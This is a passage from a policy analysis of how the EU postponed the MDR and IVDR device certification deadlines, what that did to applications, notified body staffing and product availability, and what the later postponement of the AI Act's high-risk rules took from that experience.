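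*Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) applied the same method to diagnostics, again without amendments from Parliament. According to its preamble, all risk classes needed more time so that work would reach notified bodies at a manageable pace. The table's application dates come from the European Commission, its contract dates from the Irish regulator's page, HPRA's *IVDR transitional provisions*, and its final dates from the Johner Institute, a German consultancy.

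| Law | New dates | What manufacturers had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/561 (MDR) | Start moved to May 2021 | Nothing |
| 2022/112 (IVDR) | End moved to May 2025 (class D), May 2026 (C), May 2027 (B and sterile A) | No application required |
| 2023/607 (MDR) | End moved to December 2027 (class III and most class IIb implants) or December 2028 (most others) | Apply by May 2024 and sign by September 2024 |
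| 2024/1860 (IVDR) | End moved to December 2027 (class D), 2028 (C), 2029 (B and sterile A) | Apply by May and sign by September of 2025 (D), 2026 (C) or 2027 (B and sterile A) |

The 2023 law also ended the forced disposal of stock. Under the earlier rules, nobody could supply a device that was still in a warehouse a year after its transition ended, even if it was safe. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Extension of transitional provisions related to in vitro diagnostic medical devices (IVD)* shows that these cut-off dates still existed after the 2022 extension. Abolishing them was probably the easiest decision in the four laws, because a lawfully made device doesn't become more dangerous when a deadline passes.

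### Products that stayed on sale

The 2023 extension almost certainly prevented a large loss of products. By the end of April 2024, a month before the old deadline, notified bodies had issued 4,942 first-time certificates under the MDR, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey* (2026). This figure can be compared only roughly with the 23,000 old certificates, because one new certificate can replace several old ones and firms had planned to drop some products anyway. Still, most of the remaining devices probably could not have stayed on sale. National authorities could have granted exceptions, but handling thousands of them would have been a huge task.

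Hospitals still reported shortages. If a manufacturer had decided that a certificate cost too much, the extension at best gave its device a few more years of sales. *New Data Available on the European Commission's Data Dashboard* (van Raamsdonk, 2025) compared 21,376 product certificates under the old directives with fewer than 18,500 signed contracts under the MDR, and inferred that manufacturers had discontinued some devices. That is plausible, but one contract can cover several devices, so the gap doesn't measure how many were discontinued.

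Nobody can say how many needed products the extension saved, because no EU country kept the old deadline for comparison. Some firms might have hurried if they had believed that May 2024 was final. The number of uncertified devices in 2023 is therefore a worst-case estimate of the loss, some of which would have been avoided even without the extension.

### Applications around the cut-off dates

The effect on applications is easier to test. The cut-off dates for the MDR and for class D tests under the IVDR fell a year apart, so each regulation can serve as a rough comparison for the other. The table, calculated from the Austrian institute's totals, compares March to June, the months around each cut-off, with the eight months before.

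| Applications per month | Previous eight months | March to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR in 2024, with a cut-off in May | 647 | 1,448 | +124% |
| IVDR in 2024, no cut-off | 67 | 81 | +20% |
| IVDR in 2025, with a cut-off in May for class D | 64 | 120 | +86% |
| MDR in 2025, no cut-off | 262 | 211 | −19% |

Applications rose sharply under whichever regulation had a cut-off, and changed much less under the other. The MDR result is especially convincing because applications fell back to about 500 a month after the cut-off. Contracts followed the same pattern. Notified bodies and manufacturers signed about 590 a month from July to October 2024, which included the September cut-off, and fewer than 190 a month over the next four months.

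The IVDR result is weaker. The count grew by three notified bodies during those months, and applications kept arriving at about 130 a month until October 2025. The class C cut-off in May 2026 would provide better evidence because it affected many more tests, but the Austrian study was due to end six days later.

The cut-offs therefore brought applications forward to at least two and a half years before the first final deadlines. They also created a smaller rush. Over a fifth of the MDR applications notified bodies had received by June 2024 arrived in the last four months.

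The law set a deadline for the application and the contract, but none for the technical documentation that an assessor reads. An application doesn't have to contain much. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reported in 2023 that notified bodies feared this would lead manufacturers to fail their audits later, when little time remained. Since then, most notified bodies have had customers who signed a contract and then asked to send their technical documentation late.

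### Certificates and unfinished work

The extra time had no clear effect on how many certificates notified bodies issued. They issued 1,040 first-time MDR certificates in the second half of 2023 and 1,565 in the first half of 2025, an increase of about 50%. But the number of bodies in the survey rose from 39 to 51 over those two years, and the older ones gained experience. Both changes would probably have happened without an extension, which doesn't itself add assessors.

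Firms that signed shortly before the September 2024 cut-off should mostly have received their certificates between late 2025 and early 2026, but the data become unreliable around then. The number of first-time quality management certificates rose from 5,117 in June 2025 to 7,069 in October, then fell to 6,060 in December because a few bodies had changed how they counted.

At the end of 2025, two years before the first of the final deadlines, 22 of the 52 MDR bodies said fewer than a quarter of their customers with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to move. Only seven said more than three-quarters had.

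Manufacturers' MDR files have become more complete, which is one sign that they used the extra time well. Team-NB asks its members what share of these files is complete on arrival. In 2021, 57% of the answers were in the lowest category, where less than a quarter of files are complete. That fell to 36% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since firms that have submitted one file know better what the next one needs.

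### Why notified bodies cut staff in 2025

Notified bodies cut their assessment staff while thousands of applications were still open. Team-NB's members employed 8% fewer people on assessments at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, the first fall in more than ten years. Their use of subcontractors fell by 21%, from the equivalent of 937 full-time staff to 741.

*Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Team NB as saying that its members "were forced to lay off staff in 2025 in order to maintain operations". The association said manufacturers were submitting less, and it expected this to continue until lawmakers voted on the device reform. Some notified bodies might have to close.

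Across all notified bodies, MDR applications fell from 9,144 in the first ten months of 2024 to 4,033 in the same months of 2025. The 2024 cut-off brought in about 3,200 more applications than the earlier pace would have produced, and the first ten months of 2025 fell about 2,400 short of that pace. Applications made early to meet the cut-off could account for that whole shortfall, so the fall doesn't show that firms were waiting for the reform.

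The late files fit Team-NB's explanation better. A manufacturer with a signed contract and a deadline in December 2028 had little reason to pay for a review in 2025, particularly after the Commission started work on simpler rules. This would leave a notified body with many customers but too little work, so a backlog and layoffs can exist together.

The cuts may also have been less widespread than they sound. Across all notified bodies, the number of employed assessors rose 4% in the second half of 2025, while the use of outside contractors fell 11%. Team-NB's members may have made most of their cuts earlier in the year, or bodies outside the association may have been hiring. Team-NB also had a reason to stress the damage, because it was commenting on a reform that could reduce its members' work.

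Even modest cuts could leave notified bodies short of trained assessors later, because Team-NB says that a new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training. Assessors hired in January 2027 would be ready between January and July 2028, after the December 2027 deadline for most high-risk implants.

Whether repeated delays led firms to wait is harder to establish. Manufacturers filed about 1,135 MDR applications a month in the three months after the 2023 extension and 647 a month over the next eight months. The drop suggests that firms relaxed, although the surveys had only just begun and the first totals may have been incomplete. Firms did have a clear incentive to wait. A manufacturer that certified its device in 2022 paid the full cost early, while a competitor that waited may have until 2028 and could then face lighter rules. After four extensions, firms also have some reason to expect a fifth.

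### Safety during the extra time

Patients kept access to legacy devices but had to wait longer for the stronger clinical evidence that the MDR was supposed to bring. The riskiest devices got the least extra time, but even they can stay on sale under approvals from the old directives until the end of 2027, more than ten years after lawmakers adopted the MDR in response to unsafe implants.

These devices are still supervised during the extension. A legacy device must not pose an unacceptable risk, and its maker has to follow the MDR's rules on monitoring and incident reports. A notified body also has to keep the device under surveillance, and by 26 September 2024 this responsibility had to pass to the body that had signed the new contract. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. Their reasons included failed assessments and unsatisfactory unannounced audits, but also bankruptcies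 and discontinued products, and Team-NB doesn't say how common each was.

The Commission found no major safety crisis, so there is no sign that postponing the deadlines made devices more dangerous. But the extensions may have delayed some improvements. A manufacturer loses the extra time if it significantly changes a device's design, so it may keep selling an older version until the new one has its MDR certificate.

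### How lawmakers postponed the AI rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that they instead apply six months (Annex III) or 12 months (Annex I) after it confirmed that firms had enough support in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems at the latest.

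This addressed a fault in the device transition, where the MDR began to apply before any of its standards were available. But the Commission writes the guidelines itself, so it would partly have been judging its own work. Twelve months' notice is also shorter than the 13 to 18 months that notified bodies usually need to certify a medical device.

The Commission didn't prepare an impact assessment. It called the changes technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. That is hard to accept, because the device extensions offered the obvious alternative of giving extra time only to firms that had taken certain steps.

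Parliament's committees rejected the movable start date as too uncertain and asked for fixed dates, by 101 votes to 9 (PPC Land, *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, 2026). The first round of talks with the Council failed (Böcker and Strehlau, *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, 2026), but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied. Any firm that had prepared for August had therefore paid for the work earlier than it needed to, as the most punctual device makers had.

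Lawmakers fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. This may make little practical difference. Under the Commission's plan, the Annex III rules would have started earlier only if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that support was ready, and by October 2026 only one AI standard had been cited.

Fixed dates make planning easier, but the rules will now start whether or not the standards exist. Recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". It doesn't say what happens if the Commission is late. If that happens, lawmakers would have to choose between letting the rules start without the standards and passing another postponement.

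### What the AI law took from the device extensions

Like the device extensions, the AI law sets separate dates, though mainly by keeping the gap already in the original Act. It doesn't divide medical AI by risk class. The AI rules apply to both class IIa and class III software from 2 August 2028, whereas the device extensions gave the two classes different deadlines to spread the work. Lawmakers were more generous with products already on sale, since existing AI systems are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

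The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) omits the most useful part of the device extensions, which was to attach conditions to the extra time. Every provider gets the extra time without having to set up a quality management system by an earlier date, and makers of medical AI get it without having to apply to a notified body. The only comparable deadline is for the notified bodies themselves, which must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

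There are practical reasons for this. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they have no notified body to apply to, and a biometric firm might not have found any designated body in mid-2026. But a quality management system doesn't depend on a notified body. The device laws required manufacturers to have one over two years before the final deadlines, and AI providers have had a harmonised standard for quality management since October 2026. Lawmakers could have set an interim deadline in mid-2027 for all but the smallest firms to have quality management systems in place.

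A deadline for medical AI would work best if it applied to the complete technical file. Device makers responded strongly to the deadline for applications but then often held back their documentation. A deadline for the file might simply move the rush, and some firms would submit poor files to meet it. But notified bodies would at least see how much work was coming while they still had time to train people.

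### People exposed during the delay

Consumer and rights groups object that the postponement leaves job and loan applicants unprotected. The comparison with devices strengthens their case, because the MDR's rules on monitoring and incident reporting applied to legacy devices throughout the extension. A new CV-screening tool might not be subject to any such rules.

The AI postponement also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on this status, such as reporting serious incidents, probably apply to no systems until December 2027. An applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the tool's provider may have no technical file to help prove the bias.

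Defenders of the delay can argue that starting on time would have protected few people, since most countries had not finished appointing their authorities and there were no harmonised standards. Providers would have written files that hardly anyone could check. Patients also lose less from the delay than job applicants, because the X-ray software still needs its MDR certificate.

This reply is convincing for duties that depend on standards or notified bodies, but much weaker for those a provider can carry out alone, such as registering a hiring tool, keeping records of how it works and reporting serious incidents. When lawmakers extended the device deadlines, they delayed the certificate requirements but still applied the monitoring rules. They could have divided the AI rules in the same way, and the data protection authorities had asked them to consider keeping the original dates for some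 duties.

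## Whether faster procedures and other relief worked

The four extensions gave device makers more time but didn't make any assessment shorter or cheaper. From 2022 the EU also tried to speed up certification, help manufacturers prepare, and allow exceptions for devices that patients badly need. Most of these measures were voluntary, and there is little evidence on whether they got certificates issued sooner or kept products on sale. The strictest one, a set of legal time limits for notified bodies, doesn't start until February 2027.

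### Nineteen voluntary actions

On 14 June 2022 the EU's health ministers asked the MDCG, the group of national device authorities, for urgent solutions to the certification queue. MDCG's *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022), published that August, listed 19 non-binding actions meant to make the existing rules work more efficiently without weakening them.

Several of the measures were meant to avoid unnecessary work. The MDCG advised notified bodies to use hybrid audits, conducted partly on site and partly remotely. It also encouraged them to reuse evidence from assessments under the old directives, including assessments by another body, if qualified staff judged that the evidence was still valid under the new law. For legacy devices, a body could combine its audits under the old and new rules.

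Another action reduced the checks on notified bodies. National authorities had to fully reassess each body three years after its designation and every four years after that, with a joint team of outside experts. They had planned 33 of these reviews for 2022 to 2024, when the bodies needed their staff for certification. The MDCG supported postponing the first review to as late as five years after designation.

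Certification sped up after the package. Notified bodies issued about 154 MDR certificates a month in the half-year to October 2022. Over the next two years they issued about 357 a month, based on the European Commission's reported total of 10,554 for October 2024. More bodies were working by then, but output per body also seems to have risen, from roughly five certificates a month to eight.

It's hard to credit the package with much of this, because assessors and manufacturers were also gaining experience, the pandemic restrictions had ended, and the totals mix first certificates with later ones. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much time hybrid audits or reused evidence saved.

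Some of the actions fell short. The MDCG said it would look for a quicker way to add product types to a body's designation, but three years later bodies still had to repeat the whole procedure. It also asked for fees that were easy to compare, but most bodies still don't use the common template. The package may have helped, but seven months after its release lawmakers still had to extend the original deadline.

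### Talking before the assessment

The MDCG also encouraged "structured dialogue", in which a manufacturer and its notified body discuss technical and regulatory questions before and during the assessment. Structured dialogue is one of the few remedies with an estimate of its effect. Of the notified bodies that used it, 75.7% told the Commission's researchers that it shortened assessments by less than a quarter or not at all.

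That result is modest, but it probably leaves out part of the benefit. Developers say that early talks help them plan clinical studies. A firm that avoids running the wrong study could save a year before it applies, and a notified body's estimate of its own review time would not include that saving.

Notified bodies also have to be careful about what they tell manufacturers, because the MDR forbids them to act as consultants. Ana Matos Machado, a clinical reviewer at the certifier TÜV SÜD, told a 2025 conference covered by RAPS that this makes their early talks with manufacturers more limited than the US Food and Drug Administration's. The ban makes sense, because a body that helped design a manufacturer's evidence would later be judging its own advice while being paid by that manufacturer.

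The MDR allows exchanges of technical information and regulatory guidance, but the line between guidance and consultancy is unclear. The Commission plans to define the permitted exchanges more precisely, according to Citeline's *NoBoCap*. That could help cautious notified bodies more than another general appeal to talk to their customers.

### Training and matching

Incomplete files cause much of the delay. In response to the MDCG's package, Team-NB set up courses to teach manufacturers, especially small firms, to write better files. It announced the results of the eighth session in *MDR Technical Documentation Training for Manufacturers* (2026). The courses may have contributed to the improvement in manufacturers' files since 2021, but nobody has compared firms that attended with firms that didn't.

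The EU also funded a project called NoBoCap (Notified Body Increased Capacity), which began in March 2023. According to researchportal.be's *Notified Body Increased Capacity (NoBoCap)*, the project planned a data platform where manufacturers could find notified bodies with the right expertise and free capacity, and notified bodies could learn how much work to expect over the next two or three years. The platform would also coordinate training and help move qualified people from industry and universities into notified bodies.

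The matching idea addresses a real problem, because the most common reason for refusing an MDR application is that the product falls outside the notified body's designation. Better forecasts could also have helped in 2025, when some bodies cut staff despite the backlog. But the project's description gives only aims, and there is no sign yet of published results on waiting times or recruitment. The project would also add assessors by moving experts from manufacturers to notified bodies, which may leave manufacturers with fewer people who can write a good file.

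### Exceptions for devices that patients need

Speeding up the ordinary procedure doesn't help much if a device sells too few units to cover the procedure's cost. In June 2024 the MDCG published guidance on clinical evidence for orphan devices. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has started a pilot programme to advise their developers, and the EU has offered grants. These measures make the existing route easier to follow, but stakeholders told the Commission that they still lacked a dedicated route for orphan devices.

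No published figures show how many orphan devices these measures kept on sale. MedTech Europe's survey of manufacturers' plans for orphan devices dates from the same year as the guidance, so it can't show whether the guidance changed those plans.

For breakthrough devices, the main idea is to certify earlier and collect some of the evidence later. EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) reports that experts and notified bodies saw this conditional or staged certification as a practical way to give patients earlier access under controlled conditions. It would protect patients only if notified bodies were willing to withdraw a certificate when the later evidence was missing or bad, and withdrawal is harder once hospitals depend on the device.

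The MDR already exempted 12 "well-established technologies" from some requirements, but by December 2025 the Commission had not added any others.

National authorities can also allow a device without a completed assessment if public health or patients' health requires it. They granted 750 of these derogations under the MDR and 49 under the IVDR, so this route got products to users. The number of products is smaller, though, because a manufacturer may need a separate derogation for the same device in each country. The EU had granted an EU-wide derogation only once. The MDR count starts in 2020, so some of those derogations were probably for pandemic supplies and had little to do with the certification queue.

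The duty to warn authorities about dangerous supply interruptions had produced few notices by the time of the evaluation. The Commission found that the notices help authorities understand why supplies fail and help hospitals plan, but that shortages are still difficult to predict. A warning gives a hospital time to look for a substitute, but if none exists, it helps patients only if an authority can persuade the manufacturer to keep supplying the device.

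### Time limits from 2027

The voluntary measures let each notified body decide how long an assessment should take. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), adopted on 4 May, sets the first maximum times.

| Step | Maximum time | Pauses allowed for the manufacturer to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site |
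| Assessing the product | 90 days | 4 |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days | 1 |
| Reviewing the documents for recertification | 90 days | 3 |

Under the most common procedure, the audit and the product assessment have to run in parallel. The notified body therefore has at most 140 days, or about four and a half months, between the contract and the certificate. Notified bodies now account for roughly 5.5 to 7.5 of the usual 13 to 18 months, so if manufacturers didn't become any faster, the limits would shorten the total to roughly 12 to 15 months.

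The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions or while the notified body waits for a medicines authority, an expert panel or a reference laboratory. Because the number of pauses for the manufacturer is limited, a notified body has a reason to send all its questions at once. That should help, as long as assessors don't fill the first list with every question they can think of.

The time limits are weakened because the parties can agree to delay the start of an assessment. Work must begin the day after they sign the contract "unless otherwise agreed", so a body with a long queue could ask a new customer to accept a start date six months away. A manufacturer that couldn't find another body would probably agree. The regulation also sets no specific penalty for a late assessment, so enforcement is left to the national authorities that supervise the bodies.

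The regulation also covers changes to certified devices. These changes account for most of the recent growth in MDR applications. A notified body gets 30 days to review a planned change, up to 90 more if the change needs further assessment, and 20 to update the certificate.

Before a manufacturer signs, the notified body must give it a quotation with the overall cost, likely extras, typical surveillance fees and an expected timetable. If the cost will rise by more than 10%, the body must tell the manufacturer in advance and explain why. On a quotation of €50,000, the median fee for a first product certificate, this would apply to any increase above €5,000. A small firm can then compare offers and plan its budget, although the rule doesn't cap the price.

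When recertifying devices, some notified bodies have checked only what changed, while others have nearly repeated the first assessment. Under the regulation, they must concentrate on changes, safety reports, updated clinical evidence and unresolved problems. These rules apply to certificates that expire from 25 November 2027. Most first renewals should benefit, because certificates last up to five years and notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 under the MDR by October 2022.

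The time limits and quotation rules will help far fewer of the firms now waiting, because they cover only agreements signed from 25 February 2027. Most makers of legacy devices under the MDR had to sign by September 2024, so their assessments have no time limit. A notified body that is short of staff might put this older work aside to meet the deadlines for new customers. Makers of class B diagnostic tests can still be covered, because they have until September 2027 to sign.

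MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) welcomed the regulation as an important short-term measure. But Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports that notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply. Their objection has some merit, because time limits don't increase the number of assessors. However, the limits exclude the time manufacturers spend on their own work, and more than 30% of the bodies' staff do administrative and support tasks, so there may be some room to improve.

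It will take years to find out who is right. Notified bodies must publish yearly reports on their times and median costs. The first reports, due by 30 April 2028, will cover work completed in 2027 under agreements signed after 25 May of that year, so they will contain very few full assessments. The first useful figures should come in April 2029, after the main deadlines for legacy devices under the MDR and for medical AI have passed.

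### The reform still under negotiation

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further and change the device regulations themselves. According to Trevino, its main points include an end to fixed five-year recertification, new pathways for breakthrough devices and more predictable timelines. It would also reduce fees for small firms.

The benefit of a fee reduction depends on how much of the total cost is fees. If notified bodies charged a small firm a hypothetical 25% less, the five-year cost of certifying a high-risk device would fall by about 16% using the medians in the Austrian survey, but by only 4% using the averages in the Commission's evaluation, where most of the cost is the firm's own work. Notified bodies could fund the discount by charging large customers more, but they could also quietly favor those customers over small firms.

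Ending fixed recertification would save manufacturers and assessors work, but it would remove a regular chance to find problems. Team-NB has proposed a compromise, RAPS reports, in which notified bodies would monitor a device closely at first, then adjust how often and how thoroughly they check it based on incident data, audit results and the quality of the manufacturer's systems. TÜV-Verband similarly wants to reward manufacturers that have a proven record instead of reducing checks for everyone. Both associations represent organisations that sell these checks, but their idea is still good, because PIP had passed its original assessment and later changed what it put in the implants.

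The reform is not yet law, so nobody can judge its effects. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December, and Parliament still has to agree on a final text with the Council.

### Which remedies have a counterpart for AI

The AI Act has measures similar to most of the device remedies, but there is little evidence on whether those remedies worked. The figures that exist mostly show how often people used them.

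| Evidence so far | Device remedy | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Some measured results | Structured dialogue | Regulatory sandboxes |
| | National derogations | Temporary authorisation under Article 46 |
| | Supply warnings | None, except that medical AI falls under the device duty |
| Plausible but unmeasured | Hybrid audits | Remote access to data during an assessment |
| | Reuse of earlier evidence | Combined quality systems and limits on overlapping duties |
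| | Training and NoBoCap | Training and guidance for AI providers |
| | Help for orphan devices | None |
| Too new to judge | Regulation 2026/977 and the 2025 reform | Not yet worth copying |

After a provider finishes testing its system in a regulatory sandbox, the supervising authority writes a report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Article 57 of the AI Act requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take these reports "positively into account" in order to speed up assessments to a reasonable extent.

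Sandboxes avoid the main problem with structured dialogue because the advice comes from a public authority rather than a certifier paid by the firm. They may be most useful for the CV-screening tool, whose provider has no notified body to ask. For the X-ray software, the benefit depends on whether its notified body agrees with the authority's advice. Each project also takes national officials' time, and many countries have been slow even to appoint their authorities. If dialogue with an experienced notified body usually saves less than a quarter of the assessment time, a sandbox run by a new authority is unlikely to save much more at first.

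Derogations would carry over less well. Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a high-risk system for a limited time, before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives and health. Medical AI follows the derogation rules of device law instead. A derogation makes sense when a hospital would otherwise lose a diagnostic tool, but it is hard to imagine a comparable emergency for hiring software.

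A derogation is riskier for face recognition than for a medical device, which the patient usually wants. In an urgent case, police may start using a system before they have asked for authorisation, though they must stop and discard the results if the authority refuses. If no notified bodies have been designated for biometric systems by December 2027, police forces will be tempted to treat the shortage as an emergency.

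Remote assessment should suit AI better than medical devices. An assessor may have to visit a factory to see how a firm sterilises implants, but can examine software, test results and records from anywhere. The AI Act already provides for remote access to training and test data, with security safeguards. Remote access could save travel time, but assessors would still have to understand the data.

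Many devices had already been assessed under the old directives, so their makers had evidence to reuse, but most AI systems have never had an assessment that covered bias or human oversight. Medical AI is again the exception, because its maker can add the AI Act's procedures to the quality management system it already runs for the MDR, as Article 17 allows. The CV-tool start-up has no existing system to extend, so this relief does not help it.

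The delegated acts on overlapping duties could further reduce the work for medical AI, and unlike the MDCG's guidance they will be binding. But they aren't due until August 2027, when many manufacturers should already be halfway through their assessments. The MDCG's 2022 package sensibly ruled out applying new guidance to applications already under way unless it made the process more efficient. The Commission could similarly let manufacturers choose whether to apply the acts to assessments already under way, so that nobody has to rewrite a nearly finished file.

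Firms need training for AI for the same reason as for devices. Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that unclear rules make it hard for firms to produce complete documentation for high-risk AI, which leads to extra rounds of review. But device trainers could teach from established standards and a growing number of real assessments. With one AI standard cited and few examples of an accepted file, a course in early 2027 could explain what the law requires but not reliably what an assessor will accept.
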